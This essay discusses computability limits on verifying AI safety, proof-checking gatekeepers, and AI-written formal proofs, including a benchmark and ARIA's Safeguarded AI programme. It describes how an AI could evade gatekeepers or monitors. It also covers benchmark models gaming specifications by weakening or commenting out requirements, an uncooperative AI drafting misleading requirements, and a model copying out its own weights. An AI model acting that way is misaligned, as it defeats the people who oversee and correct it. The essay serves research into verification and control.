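- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it works out that she probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it waits for no order and stops at a gym, because it calculates that she would benefit from exercise.

If people are in charge, they can order something harmful, and if the AI is in charge, people have lost control. This conflict is real but has nothing to do with computability. It is also less absolute than Yampolskiy suggests, because a car can obey every order from its passenger except an order to run someone over. He accepts that people can fully verify and control a program that plays noughts and crosses, so the disagreement is about which more advanced systems they can also verify and control.

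Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break podcast interviews down into premises. In one interview, Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said it would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, with no second chance, while the system modified itself and perhaps stored parts of its code elsewhere. *Don't Build Gods*, an episode of the podcast The Great Simplification, presents his position as the claim that safe superintelligence may be mathematically impossible.

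Perpetual motion would break a law of physics, and no comparable law forbids lasting safety. The closest thing is that a constant yearly risk, however small, eventually makes disaster almost certain. That isn't true of a risk that shrinks fast enough:

    1% every year:              0.99^100 ≈ 37% chance of surviving a century
    1%, then half each year:    1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = at most 2% risk, for ever

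Nobody knows whether people could make the risk shrink like this, and Yampolskiy has good reason to worry that they couldn't. Not all of the software would have to be free of bugs, though. The pump's limit holds despite any mistakes in the program that calculates the dose, as long as the last line and everything that runs it are correct.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 paper on alignment, makes a related leap. It uses Gödel's theorem and the halting problem to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But a system that can express unpredictable programs need not run one. For example, programmers can write the Goldbach program in the same language as a program that adds two numbers, whose behavior is easy to predict.

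### Machines that have to stop

If the trouble comes from programs that may never stop, designers could build only machines that are guaranteed to stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, and also suggest building AI from parts with proven properties. An ordinary neural network already always stops, because it does a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then gives its output. Its input also has a fixed size, so someone could in principle check every possible input, though there are usually far too many.

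Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. A program called a judge decides whether each output is acceptable before it leaves the system. If the judge rejects an output, the system instead gives a stock answer that the judge is known to accept. The final output then always satisfies the judge, whatever the network does, though the system runs more slowly and sometimes gives a useless answer. Someone still has to write the judge, which they assume has been done.

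Even if a language model always stops, an agent made by calling it repeatedly from another program may never stop. A judge that checks one output at a time may also miss harm that builds up over many steps. Melo and colleagues compare an agent with no limit on how long it runs to the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which keeps fetching water until the house floods. They would limit the total number of steps, or give the agent a penalty for running longer that outweighs anything it could gain.

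Melo and colleagues say that a guarantee of stopping makes alignment decidable, but does not ensure that a system is aligned. Decidability also requires a limit on the size of the input, which the networks they describe have. Suppose we change the Goldbach program so that it takes an even number of any size as input, checks only that number, wipes the disk if the number is a counterexample, and stops. This program stops on every input, but whether it is safe on all inputs still depends on the conjecture.

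### Finite machines and machines that change

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting AI to finite machines doesn't solve the problem. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. So no algorithm can decide, for every safety rule, whether it holds across all possible finite hardware.

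His own second corollary allows an exhaustive search to certify any one fixed finite system. He adds that the search can be hopelessly long, as in chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. That is a serious practical difficulty, but it concerns the worst case, as does the NP-completeness of network verification. Some proofs also cover infinitely many sizes at once, such as the proof about the sorting routine, which covers lists of every length.

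Gumbau Mezquita then considers AI that modifies itself. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next rewrite of itself will keep it safe. He concludes that a lasting safety certificate is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

The theorem doesn't support that conclusion, as a small example shows. Take programs that must answer every request with a number, and must never answer 7. At each rewrite, the new version answers every request with 2 more than the old version's answer to the first request:

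    start with 0:   0, 2, 4, 6, 8, …   never 7
    start with 5:   5, 7               breaks the rule at the first rewrite

This way of rewriting meets the theorem's conditions. No algorithm can give the right verdict for every starting program, partly because some programs never produce an answer. But the program that starts with 0 keeps changing forever, and it provably always follows the rule, because adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. A real AI's rewrites would be far less regular, and an AI that relied on its successors' proofs would also run into Löb's theorem. These are reasons to expect such proofs to be hard, but they don't rule out every such proof.

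He also argues that using one AI to supervise another doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI must be a general AI that also needs auditing. This is a good objection to a supervisor that has to work out for itself whether a system is safe, but it doesn't apply to a proof checker, which can stay small and simple because the system's developer has to supply the proof.

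### What a gatekeeper can confirm

Pérez-Acle gives the most precise account of these limits. He imagines an AI that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitting programs and another for forbidding them. Every verdict must come with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. He asks whether the certificates can cover every program that keeps a rule, and every program that breaks it:

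| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can they cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden act | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, with a time limit and a fixed number of requests | Yes | Yes, but slowly |

The number of the step at which a program performs a forbidden act certifies the violation, because anyone can run the program that far and check. Suppose every program that never performs the act also had a certificate. By Rice's trick, every program that never stops would then have one too. We could run any program while searching for a certificate that it never stops. Either the program would stop or the search would find a certificate, which would solve the halting problem.

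Secrets are harder because a program can leak one by staying silent. If it publishes a 7 when the secret is 0 and has published nothing so far when the secret is 1, it may be leaking the secret or may just be slow. A finite record also can't show that a program answers every request, because there are infinitely many of them, and a long wait doesn't prove that an answer will never come.

Pérez-Acle proves that, for rules about visible behaviour, certificates can cover every program in a category only if a finite record is enough to show that a program belongs to it. He therefore advises requiring visible actions where possible, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else. Once a program has done that, nothing it does later can undo it. But much of what people want from AI is that it never does certain things, and they can't always reword such a prohibition as a required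 action.

He also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook can't certify. The program searches for a certificate that the rulebook would accept as proof of the program's own safety, and performs the forbidden act if it finds one. A rulebook that never makes mistakes can't accept such a certificate, so the search never ends and the program never performs the forbidden act. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook. When Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters, each needed fewer than 1,000 extra characters.

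### Time limits

If a program is limited to T steps, a gatekeeper can run it for T steps and see what it does. No gatekeeper can be much faster than this and always be right. A programmer can write a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then, if there is time left, does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts, so any gatekeeper that finishes early is wrong about that program.

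Pérez-Acle tried this on eight gatekeepers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that ran each program for the full time was always right. At every limit, the other seven were wrong about the programs written against them. These seven included one that ran programs for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

For the same reason, it helps little that real computers have a finite number of states. Running one until it repeats a state would show everything it will ever do, but this could take an astronomically long time.

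If checking a program takes as long as running it, the gatekeeper may as well run it in a sealed environment and block the forbidden act when the program attempts it. This works well when the forbidden act is wiping a disk, but it is less useful for advice whose harm appears only after somebody has followed it.

### Two million random programs

These theorems are about the worst case, so Pérez-Acle also measured how often randomly generated programs are unsafe. He generated 2.2 million, with 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% ever performed the forbidden act, and most of those did so almost at once. Among unsafe programs of 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps wrongly passed 30.2%, a test of 16 steps 2.9%, and a test of 32 steps 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program at every length.

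For the rule about secrets, by contrast, tests of every length wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on the programs' length. At 4,096 steps, the test wrongly rejected 5,434 programs. Each published the same endless sequence for both secrets, but at different speeds, so one report was always ahead of the other when the test stopped.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". That conclusion is fair for these programs, but random strings of 24 instructions are not much like software anyone would use. The result is also least reassuring about a capable AI trying to get past a gatekeeper, which is the most important case for AI safety, because such an AI could write exactly the programs that random sampling almost never produces.

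### A result from Kolmogorov complexity

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) looks for a limit that depends on information instead of computing time. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million coin flips almost always need a program about as long as the list of results.

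Hasan considers records of single decisions, each containing an input, an output and the rule that applies. He defines a record's complexity as the length of the shortest program that prints it, and proves that for any sound set of axioms there is some n such that no proof can show that a particular record both complies with its rule and has complexity greater than n. Suppose there were such a proof for n = 1,000,000 bits. A program of perhaps 10,000 bits could search through all possible proofs, find such a proof and print the record it mentions, which would contradict the proof that printing the record takes more than a million bits.

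Hasan infers that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because the axioms only fail to prove how complex a record is, and a verifier doesn't need to prove that. Suppose a record contains a million random sensor readings and a dose of 7 milligrams, and the rule is that no dose may exceed 10 milligrams. A verifier can certify the record by checking the dose, however complex the readings are. Hasan's recommendation to attach a proof to each decision is sensible, but it doesn't depend on this theorem.

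### The cost of rejecting anything unproved

Computability theory rules out a checker that gives a correct verdict on every program. A gatekeeper can still admit only programs that come with a proof that they are harmless, and reject all others. Alfonseca and colleagues think any practical method must sometimes misjudge whether a machine is harmful. Under this policy, if the proof checker is sound, the only mistakes are rejections of harmless programs.

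According to Pérez-Acle, such a gatekeeper needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Other programs can be on the list or off it. Linux already has a gatekeeper like this for eBPF, a system that lets people add small programs to the core of a running computer. It admits only programs it can prove safe, and programmers have to rewrite any code it rejects.

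A gatekeeper that rejects everything is perfectly safe, so gatekeepers should be judged by how many useful programs they admit. In Pérez-Acle's simplest models, a crude list that bans any program containing the forbidden instruction admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For secrets, the share admitted by a similar list fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. Better methods reject far fewer safe programs. Among all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in one small language, sound checks certified 98.2% as either keeping or breaking the rule against the forbidden act, with no errors.

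The policy would reject the Goldbach program and any program designed to contradict its own gatekeeper, which would be no loss, but it would also reject useful systems whose safety nobody knows how to state or prove. These currently include every large chatbot, so a government that applied the policy to all AI would ban most of the AI people use. If the policy applied only to the last step before a dangerous action, as with the pump, it would be far less restrictive but would protect against fewer dangers.

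Cryptographers have long made this kind of compromise. RESI, a cryptographers' institute, treats impossibility results as guides to better definitions. In the 1940s Claude Shannon proved that a perfectly secret cipher needs a key at least as long as the message, which is impractical for most purposes. Cryptographers later settled for ciphers that no attacker could break with a feasible amount of computing, which made short keys possible. The security of these ciphers depends on an assumption about which problems are hard, and HAWK's designers found out how such an assumption can fail.

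## What AI-written proofs have made possible

A gatekeeper that admits only programs with proofs is useful only if enough programs have them. Until recently very few did, because experts had to write the proofs and could spend years on a small system. AI can now write many of these proofs, and the gatekeeper works even if the AI is untrustworthy.

### An untrusted author and a trusted checker

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark compared finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack. Checking a proof is much easier, so an untrusted AI can do the searching. In what Tegmark's group calls "vericoding", a person writes a formal requirement, and an AI writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it.

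Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, include a task about adding binary numbers of any length. Put into words, the requirement is:

    value of an empty list              = 0
    value of a first digit and a rest   = first digit + 2 × value of the rest

    for all lists A and B of 0s and 1s:
        add(A, B) contains only 0s and 1s, and
        value of add(A, B) = value of A + value of B

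The AI has to supply everything else. It could write a program that adds the way children do on paper, one column at a time, carrying a 1 when necessary. When both lists run out, the program writes down the last carry.

The proof is harder. The natural method is induction on the length of the lists, but after the first column there may be a carry, which the requirement doesn't mention. So the AI has to think of a stronger statement, that if the program starts with a carry of c, its result is worth A + B + c. Let the first digits be a and b, and let the remaining digits be worth A′ and B′. The program writes a digit d and carries c′, where a + b + c = d + 2c′. If the statement is true of shorter lists, then:

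    result = d + 2 × (A′ + B′ + c′)
           = (d + 2c′) + 2A′ + 2B′
           = (a + 2A′) + (b + 2B′) + c
           = A + B + c

If both lists are empty, the result is the carry, which is also right. Setting c to 0 gives the requirement. The checker confirms each line regardless of how anyone thought of including the carry.

A person still has to read the requirement, and this one is easy to misread in two ways. One is that its definition of value puts the lowest digit first, so 011 means 6. Someone who writes numbers the usual way would enter 3 and 1 as 011 and 001, and the program would return 0101, which they would read as 5, though the correct sum is 4.

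The requirement also allows any number of extra zeros at the end, because they don't change the value. Suppose a firm uses the program to publish the total of two people's salaries while keeping each salary secret. A malicious author could write the program so that the number of extra zeros equals the first salary in thousands, and it would still pass the check. Forbidding a zero at the end would prevent this, because each total would then have only one acceptable answer.

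### Verified software before AI wrote the proofs

The US military's research agency, DARPA, showed about a decade ago that verified software can withstand skilled attackers. In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, researchers used formal methods to build flight-control software, and experienced hackers then tried to break it. The hackers failed even though they had direct, privileged access, with which they almost always find a way in, according to Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity*.

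One of the verified components was seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs separate. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, it withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such attacks are only tests, but they are better tests than random trials because the attackers were looking for cases the engineers might have missed.

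The difficulty was the amount of expert work required. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) gives two main examples, the seL4 kernel and CompCert, a compiler with a proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. Each took expert teams years. The survey puts seL4 at roughly 10,000 lines of C, whereas the Linux kernel has tens of millions.

Verified systems have had errors, mostly in parts the proofs didn't cover. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers on many random programs. They found errors in CompCert too, but not in the verified stages where other compilers often failed. Some were in a part that had no proof. Others arose because the mathematical description of a processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, much as Turing had omitted the limit of 2⁴⁰. The bug found in 2026 in Lean's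 runtime, which the verified zlib relies on, was also outside the proofs. Hardware can fail as well. Omohundro, who wants far more verification, concedes that attackers who disturb neighbouring cells in memory chips are winning against defenders.

### The 2025 benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, wanted to measure how much of this work AI could take over. They collected 12,504 formal requirements from programming exercises, documentation and earlier benchmarks, and used AI to translate many of them between Dafny, Lean and Verus (a tool for programs written in Rust). An automatic solver does much of the proof in Dafny and Verus, while the author has to do more of it in Lean.

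Each AI model received a requirement with gaps where the program and proof should go. If the checker rejected its answer, the model saw the error messages and tried again, usually for up to five attempts in all. The main results, from September 2025, were:

| Language | Tasks in the main test | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 68% | 82% |
| Rust, with Verus | 2,166 | 31% | 44% |
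| Lean | 2,361 | 18% | 27% |

Tegmark quotes the last column, which is fair here because a user can run all nine models and keep any answer the checker accepts. If the models gave nine medical opinions instead, the user would still have to work out which one was right.

His figure for progress on an easier task is less fair. When people supplied the program and AI had only to complete the proof, success in Dafny rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year, but the 96% combines the results of several models, while the 68% is for one. The best single model reached 89%.

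The models wrote programs easily and struggled mainly with the proofs. On the 62 tasks about large numbers, the group that includes binary addition, the models solved 48% in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Rust, counting a task as solved if any model succeeded within ten attempts. Verus, the tool used to verify the Rust programs, requires the programmer to handle numbers too big for the machine's memory cells, which may explain part of the gap. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models did badly in Lean because their Lean training was mostly on mathematics.

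Most tasks had solutions of fewer than 100 lines, so the benchmark provides little evidence about large programs. A later thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), therefore pairs it with tasks to complete and repair proofs in an existing Lean codebase.

### What changed in 2026

A year after the benchmark, AI was writing much larger proofs. In September 2026, Claude finished a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days of mostly autonomous work. The proof ran to 13 million lines of Lean (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026).

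The most important result for software came in October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 libraries from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which looks for bugs in open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

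Claude's proofs cover 239 of the entry points through which OSS-Fuzz runs its tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the compiled program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

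The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) would take a person 25 years to read at one line a second, eight hours a day, 250 days a year. A program checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them all.

This project largely avoided the problem of writing requirements, since "don't crash" means nearly the same thing for every library. But a photo-decoding library could turn every picture into a black rectangle without crashing. The proofs also concern code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, and a model of how Linux behaves. Most laptops and phones use other processors, so the proofs don't directly cover the compiled code they run.

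Smaller projects have proved stronger properties. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that Aristotle, an AI agent from the company Harmonic, fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Equivalence is a much stronger requirement than not crashing, and it is easy to state when a trusted older version exists.

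*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how its author, a formal-methods specialist working alone, used ordinary consumer AI subscriptions to build a whole system in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design ready for the factory. Every layer is verified to some degree, but not all to the same standard. The author doesn't claim that other people could match this. The project reduced the work needed to produce proofs, but not the work needed to establish that they can be trusted.

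*Provably Safe AI*, an essay that shares its title with Tegmark's talk, had suggested that within two years AI might turn a specification for controlling an industrial process into a verified program in an afternoon. A chip and everything that runs on it took five weeks, but that is much more than one program. However, the forecast assumed that the specification already existed, and writing one for a chemical plant could take far longer than an afternoon.

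None of these projects updates the 27% figure for Lean, because their developers chose the targets and could use far more computing than five attempts require. But the projects show that the 2025 percentages are a poor guide to what AI can prove now.

### When the requirement is wrong

An AI that can't prove a requirement may try to change it. Bursuc and colleagues stopped their models from replacing a requirement with "true", which every program satisfies, and from using commands that tell the checker to accept a step without proof. They also prepared for a cleverer trick, in which a model would open a comment before the requirement and close it afterwards so that the checker would ignore the requirement, but no model tried this.

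Honest mistakes were more common. The researchers looked at five random successes from each source in each language. The checker had correctly accepted all of these programs, but about 9% of the requirements were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original. In those cases, the theorem proved wasn't the one people had wanted.

AI had translated the requirements, and a second AI had compared each translation with its source. So one model checking another's requirements wasn't enough, at least with the models of 2025. Weak requirements are easier to satisfy, so they were probably more common among the successes than in the benchmark as a whole. Still, if 24% of requirements were faulty and the faults were independent, a system with ten requirements would have all ten right only about 6% of the time.

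*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) sensibly says that AI can suggest a step for the verifier to check, or summarise what a proof has to establish so that a person can judge whether it is relevant, but that this help doesn't make a system verified. A person who reads only the summary is trusting the AI that wrote it. For the binary addition program, she would have to see the definition of value itself to notice which digit comes first.

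People have to read much less than before, but what they read matters more. Ammann writes that, as AI takes over more of the proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. She wants tools that search for surprising cases and show them to people. Such a tool could show a case such as 3 + 1 = 5 before anyone relied on the program.

### Turning a network's knowledge into code

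Tegmark's plan to run verified code instead of powerful neural networks requires each network to output what it has learned as programs with proofs. His group and the Beneficial AI Foundation are trying out their tools on the messaging app Signal, but people wrote Signal's code, so this doesn't test whether knowledge can be extracted from a network.

He concedes that people can put only a modest fraction of what they know into code. But he conjectures that this fraction grows with intelligence, since cats can't code at all, and that a near-superintelligent network could express much of its knowledge as code.

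The conjecture may be true, but two species are thin evidence for it. A rising fraction also doesn't mean that less is left behind:

    today:   100 units of knowledge, 10% extractable      90 units left in the network
    later:   1,000 units of knowledge, 60% extractable    400 units left in the network

Those 400 units could be worth a great deal of money, and a company would be tempted to run the network to get them.

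Extraction works best where success is easy to define. A neural network might learn what makes a good railway timetable and turn that knowledge into a program. Engineers could then require a proof that the program never puts two trains on the same stretch of track at once. If the network learned the wrong lessons about timetables, the program might make trains run late, but it would not schedule a collision.

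The network could also write a program to recognise pedestrians, but without a formal requirement there would be nothing to prove. Some skills may also have no description much shorter than the network's weights, and a program that multiplies the same billions of weights is as hard to verify as the network. Judging whether advice is kind probably has both problems.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

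Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first, set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped the demonstration would persuade people that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified gatekeeper.

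The plan included £18 million for machine learning, to build AI that was good at the necessary modelling and proving. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled that phase. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the money was meant to produce, and that ARIA would more likely than not have chosen no team. The agency's technology chief asked why they didn't stop immediately.

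ARIA moved the £18 million to tools that any AI could use to write and check proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent signals over dedicated wires but now often use the internet, where attackers can reach them. The precedent was HACMS. Kathleen Fisher, who had run that program, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

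In May 2026 Ammann, by then the programme's director, published a new thesis with two reasons for the change of course: AI was progressing quickly, and governments had become less likely to agree in time to require gatekeepers. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and runs until the end of 2027.

One reason is that AI turned out to be better at formal work than ARIA had planned for, which supports the technical side of the idea. The other is that the political side has gone badly, because a gatekeeper doesn't protect anyone from a company that doesn't use one. A verified firewall can protect a power station from anyone's AI without that company's cooperation, but it can't stop an AI from persuading the station's manager to open the gates.

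ARIA has therefore not tested whether a gatekeeper could contain a very capable AI. It may later test part of this, since Ammann still hopes to certify controllers that contain neural networks, for instance in energy and transport. She also raises a doubt about relying on AI to write the proofs. The proofs don't require blind trust in the AI, but how much it helps still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. An uncooperative AI couldn't get a false theorem past a sound checker, but it could stop looking for true ones or draft misleading requirements.

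### Verified software around an unverified model

Much of the current work is about the software that runs AI models. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, an ARIA-funded project involving Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. Its researchers want to verify the software that takes questions from users, passes them through a language model and returns the answers. One chip often handles several customers' questions at once, so an error could show one company's documents to another.

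Engineers make this software fast with tricks such as storing the results for text that many questions share. Keystone's researchers hope to prove that an optimised version still computes the function it should. If they succeed, users will know that an answer is what the model's weights produce. The proof would cover only the software, so a model whose weights produce fraudulent advice would still give that advice.

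Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on, which is a separate question from whether the models are safe.

Secure infrastructure can still limit what an unsafe model does. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for proofs that this infrastructure has particular security properties, partly because people may be unable to monitor everything that AI agents do. One useful property would be a limit on how much data can leave a system. Such a limit could stop a model's weights from getting out quickly, whether a thief or the model itself is trying to copy them. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte:

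    research cluster, limit of 1 gigabyte a day:          1,000 days to copy the weights out
    chatbot, a billion answers a day of 2 kilobytes each:  2 terabytes a day, so half a day

On the research cluster, a proof that the limit holds would give people almost three years to notice a theft. A popular chatbot has to send out so much text that the same kind of limit, set high enough for normal use, would hardly slow a thief down. Its operators would need a separate limit for each user and a way to tell whether a million accounts belonged to the same user.
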